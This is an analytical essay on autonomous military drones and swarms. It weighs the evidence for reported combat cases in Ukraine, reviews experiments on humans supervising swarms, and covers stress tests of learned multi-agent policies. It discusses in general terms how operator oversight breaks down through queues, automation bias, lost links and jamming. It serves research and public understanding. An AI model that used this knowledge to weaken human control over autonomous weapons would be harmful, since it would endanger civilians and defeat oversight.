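In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone that had lost contact with its operator hit what was probably a Russian tank. The operator had already chosen the target, and guidance software flew the last part of the attack, Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame writes in Salon. Auterion's demonstration in Maryland divided the work in the same way, but not because of a problem with the operator's link.

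McAuliffe mentions one Ukrainian module that guides a drone over the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres per hour. If the link fails at the start of that stretch, the operator can no longer call the drone off, and their last view of who is near the target is 18 seconds old at impact.

Armies accept this because the software makes strikes much more likely to succeed. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It summarises this as a three- to fourfold increase, which matches only the cautious end of its ranges (20 to 70 percent). It also acknowledges that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", which means a strike can meet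 that standard and still damage something nearby.

According to the Institute for the Study of War, both sides had trouble fielding drones with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025, and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. A thin cable connects these drones to the pilot, which prevents jamming and lets a person make every decision. McAuliffe knows of no reliable count of drones with autonomous functions but thinks such drones are a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used.

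### The V2U

The Russian V2U drone may also choose its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that it could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Russian forces were then using it on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine. It carried a small Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia processor.

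That version navigated by comparing its camera image with stored photographs of the terrain, but an operator could also fly it by hand through a Ukrainian mobile network, according to United24 Media. McAuliffe writes that variants recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest operator control. If they had no other link, nobody could have flown or recalled them after launch.

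A drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not need a radio, so a missing radio does not show that software picked the target. The claim that it did depends on the recognition software. Calibre Defence says the V2U could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself "if the models have been effectively trained". TechRadar notes that no other source has independently confirmed the agency's classification of the V2U as an AI-enabled weapon. If the agency is right, the crew decided to use force when it launched the drone, and software chose the individual vehicle.

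Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* raises the possibility of a "swarm" of several V2Us that search for vehicles matching stored images. Without radios, the drones could not bid for tasks or share which vehicle each had targeted, so two might attack the same one. They could perhaps follow each other by camera. If not, several V2Us over one area would be operating independently rather than as a swarm.

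### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. In August, The New York Times reported that software had chosen the final aim point.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) describes how Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators reached that conclusion. They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a site such as the petrol station, and that the software then searched near the site for objects it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks. If they are right, layer 3 was divided, with people choosing the site and software choosing the object there.

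Headlines, including Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), called the drone "fully autonomous". McAuliffe considers it less autonomous than the V2U because people had picked the location. A pilot aiming at the same tanks could also have killed people, because sending an armed drone to a petrol station in a city endangers civilians. But a pilot with live video could have seen the people and broken off the attack.

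The investigators found that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for an operator's link. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones contained small Nvidia computers, and the memory of one was unencrypted, so specialists could read its terrain images and code. They said the code showed which kinds of target the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

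Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish report, notes that the missing antenna would not by itself prove autonomous targeting, because the drone could have followed a preset route. The radio silence would not prove it either, for the same reason. The code is much stronger evidence, but outsiders depend on the Ukrainian specialists' reading of it.

New York Times reporters photographed the computers inside two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictured device was its product. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so its evidence about that drone consists of the investigators' word and the drone's similarity to the others.

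The Insider's retelling, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), presents the deaths as documented. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, was more cautious in the Polish account, saying that if the findings hold, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

It is also unclear why the drone hit a wall. The software may have locked on to the wrong object, but a steering fault or damage from air defences could also have caused the miss. The miss is therefore poor evidence of how well the recognition worked.

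### Crimea, Chasiv Yar and two older claims

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, made a similar claim about Ukraine's own drones in July 2026. He said Ukraine had carried out strikes in Crimea with a drone that chooses its targets and has no radio link to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it. The claim is somewhat more credible because it fits badly with the defence ministry's rule that a person must verify targets, and officials rarely volunteer such things without reason. However, Ukraine also gains if Russia believes it. Fedorov gave no date for the strikes, and nobody has published wreckage or footage that would show whether the drone chose the targets.

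An older Ukrainian case surfaced in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, with no human oversight. The journal treats the report as unconfirmed. McAuliffe adds that the drones were reportedly preprogrammed, so it is unclear whether they chose their own targets.

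In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had pursued retreating fighters the year before. This claim is still repeated, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. The panel described the Kargu-2 as able to attack without a data link, but did not establish that one had done so in that battle or had killed anybody. The manufacturer said that an operator has to choose the target.

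The other claim concerns Gaza in May 2021, where Israel's military said it had used a swarm of small drones to find and identify militants. New Scientist and others presented this as the first combat use of an AI-guided swarm. The Israeli side provided the information but gave no technical detail about how the drones divided the work, so it is unclear whether they coordinated among themselves or followed a central plan.

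### Swarmer

The best-documented software for task scheduling in combat comes from Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported on its use in September 2025. In a typical mission, according to The Decoder, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two armed drones follow. The drones decide among themselves which one attacks and when. Cherevko (2025) writes in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* that they can also adapt when a battery runs low.

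This is scheduling, but on a small scale. Two armed drones can attack in only two orders, and a hand-written rule based on distance and battery level would be enough to choose the order.

An officer told The Wall Street Journal that his unit had used the software more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had used up to eight, and tests had involved 25. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor repeats these figures and reports that a mission needed three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator), compared with nine without the software. A three-drone mission therefore still needed one person per drone.

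The accounts differ on what people decide. According to the Kyiv Independent, they select targets and authorise strikes. According to The Decoder, the operator marks the area to be attacked. The difference is small if that area is a single trench, but if it covers several square kilometres and contains many vehicles, the software also chooses what to hit and so takes over part of layer 3.

Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, has described a hypothetical mission with wider delegation. In his example, quoted in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), ten drones are assigned an area that contains tanks or electronic warfare systems and must find and strike them according to preset priorities. NATO doctrine calls such an area a "kill box". Kupriienko says the person who assigns the task remains responsible for ensuring that no civilians are inside, as with rocket artillery.

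The comparison with artillery is imperfect because a swarm can take longer to strike. Rockets usually land within a minute or two of firing, so the commander's check is still recent. If the drones search for 20 minutes, someone can walk into the area after the check. A person watching could stop the attack, but Kupriienko also says that with a swarm, unlike with a single drone, human "intervention becomes impossible". He concludes that the software must handle failures such as lost links and navigation errors by itself. Elsewhere he describes one operator who supervises the whole mission, but if that operator can only watch and not intervene, they are not on the loop.

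His definition of a swarm is also demanding, since it requires every drone to know everything about all the others, without a leader. Most of the simulations of learned schedulers assume the same shared knowledge, which in combat depends on radios that work under jamming. In April 2026 Swarmer announced a partnership with Himera, a Ukrainian maker of jam-resistant radios. The Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia avoided the problem by not transmitting, but could not then reassign tasks by radio when one was lost.

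### How much combat use there has been

Swarmer's figures are far larger than the officer's. The company claimed tens of thousands of combat missions in 2025 and more than 100,000 by spring 2026. Kupriienko says that one swarm can now include up to 690 drones, but he also told interviewers that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread and that the company had spent the previous six or seven months preparing its system for groups of ten or more small attack drones. The mission count probably includes flights in which the software did something other than run a swarm, and 690 appears to be the software's limit rather than the size of any swarm used in combat. Swarmer listed its shares on Nasdaq in March 2026, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers.

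Outside assessments are more modest. Ukraine's Arms Monitor found that some authors described the software as in testing or in isolated use, while others called its use regular. Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, judged that Russian and Ukrainian systems "remain primarily operator-driven" despite claims of swarm AI. RUSI judges that Ukraine has shown drones acting as one system "to an extent", and quotes a Ukrainian specialist who calls the combat swarm "the holy grail".

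### What each source can establish

Wreckage is the hardest evidence to fake on a large scale, and it can show what computer and sensors a drone carried and that it had no radio. If the memory is readable, it can also show what the software was built to recognise. But the most informative wreckage comes from drones that failed to explode, which may not be typical. Wreckage is also of little use for judging how often the software chose correctly, because that requires knowing what else was in view and what the crew had ordered.

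The manufacturer knows how it built the software but also has to sell it. An officer who uses it can report how many drones flew and who approved the strike, but cannot tell whether the scheduler was trained or hand-coded. Intelligence agencies have access to captured equipment, but they work for one side of the war. Ukraine has reasons to emphasise Russian autonomy, and Russia has reasons to keep quiet about its failures.

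Press reports are most useful when journalists check something themselves, as the reporters in Zaporizhzhia did with the computers. The number of articles matters much less, because many share a source. Meduza, The Insider, Semafor and Rzeczpospolita all draw on the same New York Times investigation, and most accounts of the three-drone missions are based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

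No source has published an error rate for any of these systems. Calculating one would require a record of every launch, including those in which the drone attacked the wrong object or found nothing.

### Has a trained scheduler flown in combat?

No public case shows a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning being used in combat. In most cases there was no scheduler, since the software steered one drone or chose an object for it. If the reading of their code is right, the Zaporizhzhia drones clearly used learned software, but to recognise objects. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the system had been trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. This may mean reinforcement learning in a simulator, but engineers also use simulated scenes to train ordinary image recognition.

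Swarmer is the most plausible candidate for having used a trained scheduler in combat. Its missions reportedly inform its "machine-learning models", and Kupriienko says that truly autonomous coordination will need supercomputers and new training models. It is unclear from published descriptions whether the present models assign tasks, recognise vehicles or do something else. Kupriienko also wants to be able to trace every error to its cause, which is easier with written rules, but this is an aim of the company's testing and does not show how its scheduler works. Companies and armies keep such details secret, so a trained scheduler may have flown without outsiders knowing.

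Even a captured computer with readable files might not show how a swarm's scheduler was trained. If investigators found a neural network that took in the positions and battery levels of eight drones and assigned their tasks, they would know that the scheduler was learned. But engineers can train such a network by trial and error or by making it copy the schedules of an exact solver, and the finished network can look the same either way. To tell which method was used, investigators would need training files, company documents or the engineers' testimony.

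## Experiments on people supervising swarms

Official rules that call for human judgement do not ensure that an operator has time to exercise it. Suppose a swarm sends its operator six requests a minute, and each takes 20 seconds of thought. The operator can answer only three a minute, so after ten minutes 30 requests are waiting. A request that arrives then gets its answer about ten minutes later, when the situation that prompted it has probably passed.

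### Fan-out

Researchers estimate how many robots one person can manage with a figure they call fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper about a software system for swarms, gives the formula that Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to spend on it each time. If a drone can fly by itself for 300 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can supervise, is 320/20 = 16. The operator attends to all 16 drones in 320 seconds and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

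The formula assumes that the robots are identical and leaves out the time the operator needs to switch between drones. It also leaves the operator no spare time. The 16 drones raise three requests a minute, exactly as many as one person can answer, so the operator can keep up only if the requests arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, queues form well below that limit. By a standard result in queueing theory, if each request takes exactly 20 seconds to answer, requests wait an average of 10 seconds when 1.5 arrive per minute and 90 seconds when 2.7 do.

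Measured limits on how many robots one person can supervise are mostly modest. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises a study in which Olsen and Wood had people assign goals to simulated search robots. Adding robots helped up to about eight, with diminishing returns after that. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work that found a limit of eight to twelve. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was 2.30 for robots that could make their own plans and 1.66 for robots that could not. Fan-out is the inverse of the share of the operator's time that one robot takes, so these values correspond to shares of about 43% and 60%. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that the limit varies too much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour for a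 universal number to be practical.

Fan-out rises sharply when one order moves a whole group. If a 20-second order sends out ten drones, the interaction time is 2 seconds per drone, and the formula gives 302/2 = 151. But the formula counts only the time needed to give orders, so an operator who can direct 151 drones may not know what most of them are doing.

### The OFFSET exercise of November 2021

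DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tried group orders on real robots in six field exercises, the last in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the measured workload of the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm there. It concludes emphatically that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

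The swarm consisted of small quadcopters and wheeled robots that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. They searched a mock town for a "high-value target" and then secured it. The commander worked out of sight of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model, like a sand table. This has advantages over an ordinary screen. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a similar interface, explains that many control stations scatter information across camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, so the operator has to combine these mentally and keep translating between the map's orientation and the drone's.

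The commander chose a "tactic", such as surveying a building or forming a cordon, from a library that people had written, and rarely steered a robot directly. A dispatcher program then scheduled the robots by a written rule (layer 4), picking ones that were close by and had the right equipment. Each robot planned its own route and steered itself. The team also wrote a plan for each mission in advance, and the commander released it phase by phase.

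To measure workload, the team had the commanders wear a chest strap and a microphone and put a noise meter on the table. Every five seconds, neural networks turned heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise into a score, with 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable readings, 377 were overloads, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues report this share as 3.2%, but their counts give 3.1%.

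The overloads came in clusters. On the day of a demonstration for visitors, the commander had to launch all the robots at once and keep them busy, and 70 of 432 readings (16.2%) over 35 minutes were overloads. Robots blocked each other above the launch area, and the commander had to work out which returning robots had finished their tasks and which had been knocked out in the exercise. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It came a day later, when the radio network kept failing as the commander tried to get orders through.

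These scores have a large gap because the team did not measure visual workload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they used the average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. The visual part of the score would therefore stay the same even if a commander had too much to look at, and one of the commanders rated visual load as the largest part of the total.

The "100 robots" in the title include simulated ones. During the demonstration, the commander launched 74 different real robots, and the count reached 103 only after the team had added 30 simulated ones. On the day with the most real robots, 140 in the launch area, the two commanders shared the work. Other people swapped batteries, watched for safety and ran the dispatcher.

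Even so, the study is good evidence that a trained person giving group orders can keep many robots busy for hours, usually without being overwhelmed. It gives little evidence about whether that person could judge targets. Printed tags stood for civilians, enemies and explosives, and the software looked up each tag's meaning in a table, so the commander never had to decide whether a blurred shape was a truck. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the network had limited capacity. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more error-prone recognition software might raise the workload. They measured the commanders' workload but not how many of their decisions were correct.

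The study offers even less evidence about overseeing a learned policy, because the dispatcher followed a rule that anyone can understand and both commanders had helped to develop the system. One shift hinted at what happens when a commander loses trust in the dispatcher. The dispatcher mixed real and simulated drones, so the commander had to pick simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. The commander reported feeling "red lined". A learned scheduler might send a distant drone for a reason nobody can tell from the display, leaving the commander to choose between trusting it and picking drones by hand.

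### Missing what happens on the screen

Hunt and colleagues tested how well people notice a change in a swarm. They showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and viewers had to name its colour. They did worse when the swarm had just grown by eight or more drones than when its size had stayed the same, and slightly better when it had just shrunk by as much. Changes of two drones made little difference to accuracy, but after a small decrease people often still rated their workload as if the swarm were larger.

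How busy people feel is thus a poor guide to what they miss. The OFFSET data also suggest this, since the commanders' own workload ratings were mostly lower than the scores from the sensors. Hunt and colleagues note that real software could often flag a lost drone automatically, so the test measures how much a person can keep track of, not how they would handle a failure.

Seven seconds is also too short for operators to get bored. Hunt and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that too little to do may harm vigilance, but their experiment does not test this. OFFSET does not either, because none of its readings fell in the "underload" range, partly because it averaged visual load, which hides quiet moments as well as hectic ones. The best evidence on long, uneventful supervision comes from other fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research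 on automation and on people who oversee AI agents, mostly in civilian software work. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve. It also describes how people who rarely do a task themselves become worse at taking it over. It is a position paper with no new experiment, and applying it to drone operators is an inference, though a plausible one.

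The inference is plausible because serious errors may be rare. If one in 200 of the swarm software's proposals is wrong and the operator checks three a minute, the operator will see a wrong one about every 67 minutes, after about 199 correct ones.

*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in an underground robot contest that allowed each team one human supervisor. The team had designed its robots to need very little help. At the first event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for objects they found, and the engineers then gave the supervisor more ways to intervene. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew.

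Operators can catch only errors that the interface shows them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, which reviews research on people working with swarms, stresses that software has already filtered, combined and ranked what operators see. Summaries such as heat maps reduce workload, but Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need to see single drones to find a fault. A display that leaves out detail to make 100 drones manageable can therefore hide a fault in one of them.

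### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias means relying on software more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion means rejecting software that deserves to be trusted. Both have contributed to deaths. According to Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, automated tracking and identification errors in the Patriot air-defence missile system contributed to accidents that killed three people in 2003. The units involved routinely relied on the system's automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the crew rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

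Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military identification task. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. Kahn and colleagues then gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer.

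The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. These rates understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they also count rounds in which the advice was right. For the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The gap may come from training, as the researchers suggest, or from the kind of person West Point admits. The civilians also scored only 52% in practice, close to guessing, which gave them good reason to take advice, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

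The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but the real rate of aversion is probably much lower. The analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, leaving nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516.

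Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Operators in the field would get such assurances from manufacturers and test agencies, so their trust could be only as well founded as the testing.

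Better software may make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Their own experiment tested only errors of acting on wrong advice. It could not test errors of omission, in which the software raises no alarm and the person does nothing. Errors of omission matter most to someone who watches a swarm and intervenes only when something looks wrong.

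### Correcting a plan before the swarm flies it

An operator can check a whole plan instead of judging actions one at a time. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), ten drone operators directed three simulated drones that mapped a disaster area, looked for survivors and relayed radio signals. A language model turned the operator's request into a plan. The operator saw a summary, the model's reasoning and the code, and could demand changes before any drone flew. A collision, a lost radio link or entry into a zone of dangerous wind counted as mission failure.

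| Method (100 missions each) | Missions that succeeded | Average mission time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code | 87% | 1,295 seconds |
| Model's first plan flies without review | 62% | 387 seconds |
| Operator reviews and corrects the plan | 94% | 463 seconds |

Human correction thus added 76 seconds and prevented most of the failures. Half of the failures without review (19 of 38) were collisions with wind zones, which appeared at random places at least a minute into the mission, so nobody could have seen them in a plan. Operators must have avoided them by sending corrections during the flight, for instance after a weather alert, so not all of the 32-point gain came from checking plans before launch. The workload figures are unreliable because workload is lower with human feedback than without it in the table, but higher in the text.

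*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system with up to 40 simulated robots in a chemical plant with fires, leaks and injured people. Rules written in formal logic fix the order in which tasks may happen, a language model breaks each task into steps, and an optimisation program assigns the steps to robots. The operator confirms or changes the results along the way. Without the human check, planning took 2.5 seconds instead of 15.2, but the number of finished tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4 and a score for plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9. The fall in finished tasks is more convincing evidence that the check helps, because the quality score measures how close a plan comes to the experts' own and so naturally favours plans that people have corrected.

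In a test with 18 volunteers, the system reduced the average number of interventions by 77% compared with manual planning, from 3.49 to 0.79. Reviewing was easier for the three volunteers with relevant expertise, who used the controls more than the others and ended up with better plans.

Even so, a single operator performed 140 actions on the interface in one 11-minute simulation, or one every 4.7 seconds. The most frequent actions concerned identifying and verifying what the robots had seen. Help with scheduling did not remove this work, which OFFSET had avoided by using printed tags. In a small trial with real hardware, three operators supervised only eight robots.

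The learned component in both studies was a language model, which produces a plan that people can read. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may produce only the next action for each drone, as Lamenza and colleagues' steering policy does. To review such a policy before launch, a team would have to run it in a simulator and show the operator what the drones did, and the real flight could still differ. None of these experiments put a person in charge of a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning.

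### Approval, plan review and veto

An operator can approve each action, approve a plan, or watch with the power to stop what is happening.

| | Approving each action | Approving a plan | Watching with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can catch | A wrong object or a badly timed action | Forgotten sites, a wrong order, routes through forbidden areas | Visible misbehaviour, including events that nobody planned for |
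| Tends to miss | Faults in the overall schedule | Whatever changes after approval | Errors that look normal on the display |
| Under time pressure | Requests pile up, or the person approves without looking | The person skims, and one error can affect the whole swarm | Actions go ahead unexamined |
| When the link fails | The swarm cannot take new actions | The swarm can continue with an ageing plan | Nobody can stop the swarm |

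Approving each action worked in the Swarm Forge trial, where commanders rejected the white pickups, but it is slow. If the swarm makes six proposals a minute and each takes 20 seconds to examine, the operator can examine only 180 of the 360 that arrive in an hour. If one in 20 is wrong and the operator never makes a mistake, requiring approval stops every wrong action but also forgoes 171 good ones. If actions instead go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, all the good ones proceed, but so do 9 wrong ones that the operator had no time to examine. A veto also requires the software to wait long enough, since an operator who needs 20 seconds cannot stop an action that the software takes after ten.

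Commanders under pressure will be tempted to switch from requiring an operator's approval to relying on the operator's veto, because this removes the queue of proposals awaiting approval without adding staff. The operator's screen and workload may stay the same, but a proposal that nobody has looked at now goes ahead.

Reviewing plans saves time because an operator can see some faults at a glance, such as a route on a map that crosses a forbidden area. This helps when five minutes spent on a plan with 60 actions leaves only five seconds for each. Objects that the drones have not yet found are hard to judge from a plan, so an operator could approve the schedule as a plan and still approve each use of force separately, as long as the swarm does not request approval more often than one person can answer.

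A lost link affects the veto most. On 17 November 2021, at the OFFSET exercise, the commander launched a mission in strong wind while the interface was receiving no position data. Some older quadcopters began to fall almost at once. The commander could not issue orders until the data returned, and began to recall the remaining drones of that type about six minutes after the launch. On another occasion, the positions on the display were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," one commander said. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 300 metres in that time, so even a veto that gets through may be based on positions that are wrong by hundreds of metres.

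Designers can reverse the default, so that drones turn back when they have not heard from the operator for a set time. This keeps a person in control when the link fails, but lets an enemy make the swarm turn back by jamming its radio. Armies that buy autonomous drones because they expect jamming have a strong reason to leave that feature out.

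## Stress tests of learned policies

An operator who can only veto needs to know what the swarm should be doing in order to recognise errors on the display. How predictable a learned policy is depends on whether the designer must predict the behaviour of one aircraft, of the group, or of either in conditions unlike training.

Testing is easiest with one aircraft in familiar conditions. The trained network always gives the same command, or the same set of probabilities, for the same observation, so an engineer can enter any observation and see the response. But there are too many observations to test them all. In the data-collection study by Lamenza and colleagues, each drone's network receives the positions of up to 12 sensors and 7 teammates. If each of these 19 objects could be in only 100 places, there would be 10³⁸ possible observations. Designers test a tiny sample and assume that the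 network behaves similarly for observations between the tested ones.

### A flock that grows too wide

A group can behave in ways that no member's policy specifies, which engineers call emergent behaviour. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a harmless example in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*. A leader drone flies along a list of waypoints. The followers have no destination or radio link and cannot tell which drone is the leader. Each has a laser distance sensor (lidar) and a learned policy that sets its velocity. Training rewarded the followers for staying close to other drones without hitting them, avoiding obstacles, flying steadily and keeping neighbours in view. The flock follows the leader because the nearest followers stay close to it and the others stay close to them.

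The researchers trained the policy with four followers and then ran it with two to ten, simulating 100 flights in each setting. The table shows the percentage of flights in which every drone reached the destination without a collision.

| Followers | No obstacles | Gaps of at least 10 metres | Gaps of at least 5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| 4 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| 6 | 100 | 96 | 88 |
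| 8 | 98 | 84 | 56 |
| 10 | 93 | 70 | 46 |

Larger flocks spread sideways instead of stacking up. The lidar covers only 7 degrees below the horizon and 52 degrees above it, so a drone that climbs far above its neighbours loses track of them. With ten followers, the flock is about 4.6 metres across, which leaves less than 20 centimetres on each side of a 5-metre gap, before counting the size of the drones.

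Level flight also keeps the small flock of five drones together. When Choi and colleagues removed the reward for steady flight and trained a new policy, success without obstacles fell from 100% to 11%, because followers drifted up or down and lost their neighbours. But level flight makes a flock of eleven too wide, and a test of one follower behind one leader would not reveal this.

Delays can also make two drones unstable as a pair even when each works properly. Suppose two survey drones should fly 10 metres apart but are 14 metres apart. Once a second, each drone measures the gap and moves to correct half the error. If the measurements are up to date, the gap is correct after one second.

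Now suppose every measurement is one second old. If an engineer tests one drone beside a hovering partner, the gap goes from 14 metres to 12, 10, 9, 9, 9.5 and 10, then stays close to 10. Each drone passes this test. When both drones correct the gap, it goes from 14 metres to 10, 6, 6, 10, 14 and 14, and the cycle keeps repeating. This happens because each drone responds correctly to what it measures without allowing for the other's correction.

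Researchers knew about such effects in hand-written swarms long before they studied learned ones. *Collective motion patterns of swarms with delay coupling* (2016) and *The Dynamics of Interacting Swarms* (2018) describe how communication delay creates new patterns of movement and lets random disturbances switch a swarm from one pattern to another. In *Unstable oscillations and bistability in delay-coupled swarms* (2020), each agent is drawn to where its neighbours were a moment ago. These models have only a few rules, so researchers can calculate when the pattern will change. A neural network can't be reduced to a few rules in this way, so designers mostly have to run it to find its group patterns.

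Some of the results are hard to explain. In one set of tests by Lamenza and colleagues, a single drone took 119 seconds on average to collect all the data, but two drones took 149. An unfinished mission counted as 500 seconds, so a few failures may account for the difference. Three drones took 85 seconds when each received both teammates' positions and only 47 when each received just the nearest one's, although most engineers would expect the extra information to help.

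### Lost teammates

Lamenza and colleagues trained a policy on teams of one to eight drones, and it kept working when drones dropped out. In 2,000 simulated missions per setting, it completed 99.6% of missions when no drones failed and 99.7% when each drone had a 0.2% chance of failing at every time step. A policy trained only on teams of five did much worse as losses became more likely.

These failures were unusually clear-cut, because a failed drone vanished from its teammates' data at once. A real drone that goes silent may have crashed or only lost its radio, so its teammates cannot tell whether to take over its work.

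Data from teammates can spread a failure. *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested policies for several drones carrying a load on cables, with one drone failing in flight. A policy that used the states of neighbouring drones began to oscillate strongly, and the failed drone, hanging from its cable, repeatedly hit the ground. A policy without this data compensated for the loss. Many learned schedulers in simulation studies depend on this kind of shared data.

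### Missing messages and sensor readings

Lost messages affect some designs much more than others. *EgoSwarm* (2026) tested robots trained to work together from human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. With 30% of messages missing and an extra 0.1-second delay, their average success rate across three tasks fell by 5.5 percentage points, to 66.7%.

*Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) switched off communication among four agents for a set share of the time, with 50 runs per setting. Success declined gradually as that share increased, and when messages were missing 95% of the time, only one agent finished the task. Although the policy had never trained with missing messages, it still worked under moderate losses because it plans several steps ahead and can keep following its plan.

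Other designs replace missing messages with predictions of their content. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026) reports that the performance of a standard version of this method collapsed in some tasks when communication was very unreliable, while a version trained to focus on the predictions that matter most for the team's score held up even when reliability fell below 40%. Designs also differ in how well they tolerate missing sensor readings. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), when one agent lost its audio input half of the time, the main design's success rate fell from 91.4% to 85.2%, while a simpler design's dropped to 30.9%.

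These message losses were mostly random, but an enemy's jamming may not be. If jamming cuts the link when the team most needs it, the damage could be much greater than in a test with the same percentage of missing messages.

### The same policy in a simulator and on a real track

Most of these tests took place in simulators, which can have the same errors as the simulator used for training. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between simulation and reality with 1:18-scale model cars. They trained three policies with four simulated cars at an intersection, then ran them with three cars on a larger road network. Each setting had 27 runs of 18 seconds.

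The cars collided 0.37 times per 100 metres in the simple simulator, 2.10 times in a more detailed one built from measurements of the real cars, and 4.49 times on the real track. The real-track rate was 12 times the rate in the simple simulator and amounted to nearly two collisions per run, although a few bad runs account for many of them. The researchers had also tried five real cars, but used only three because five collided so often.

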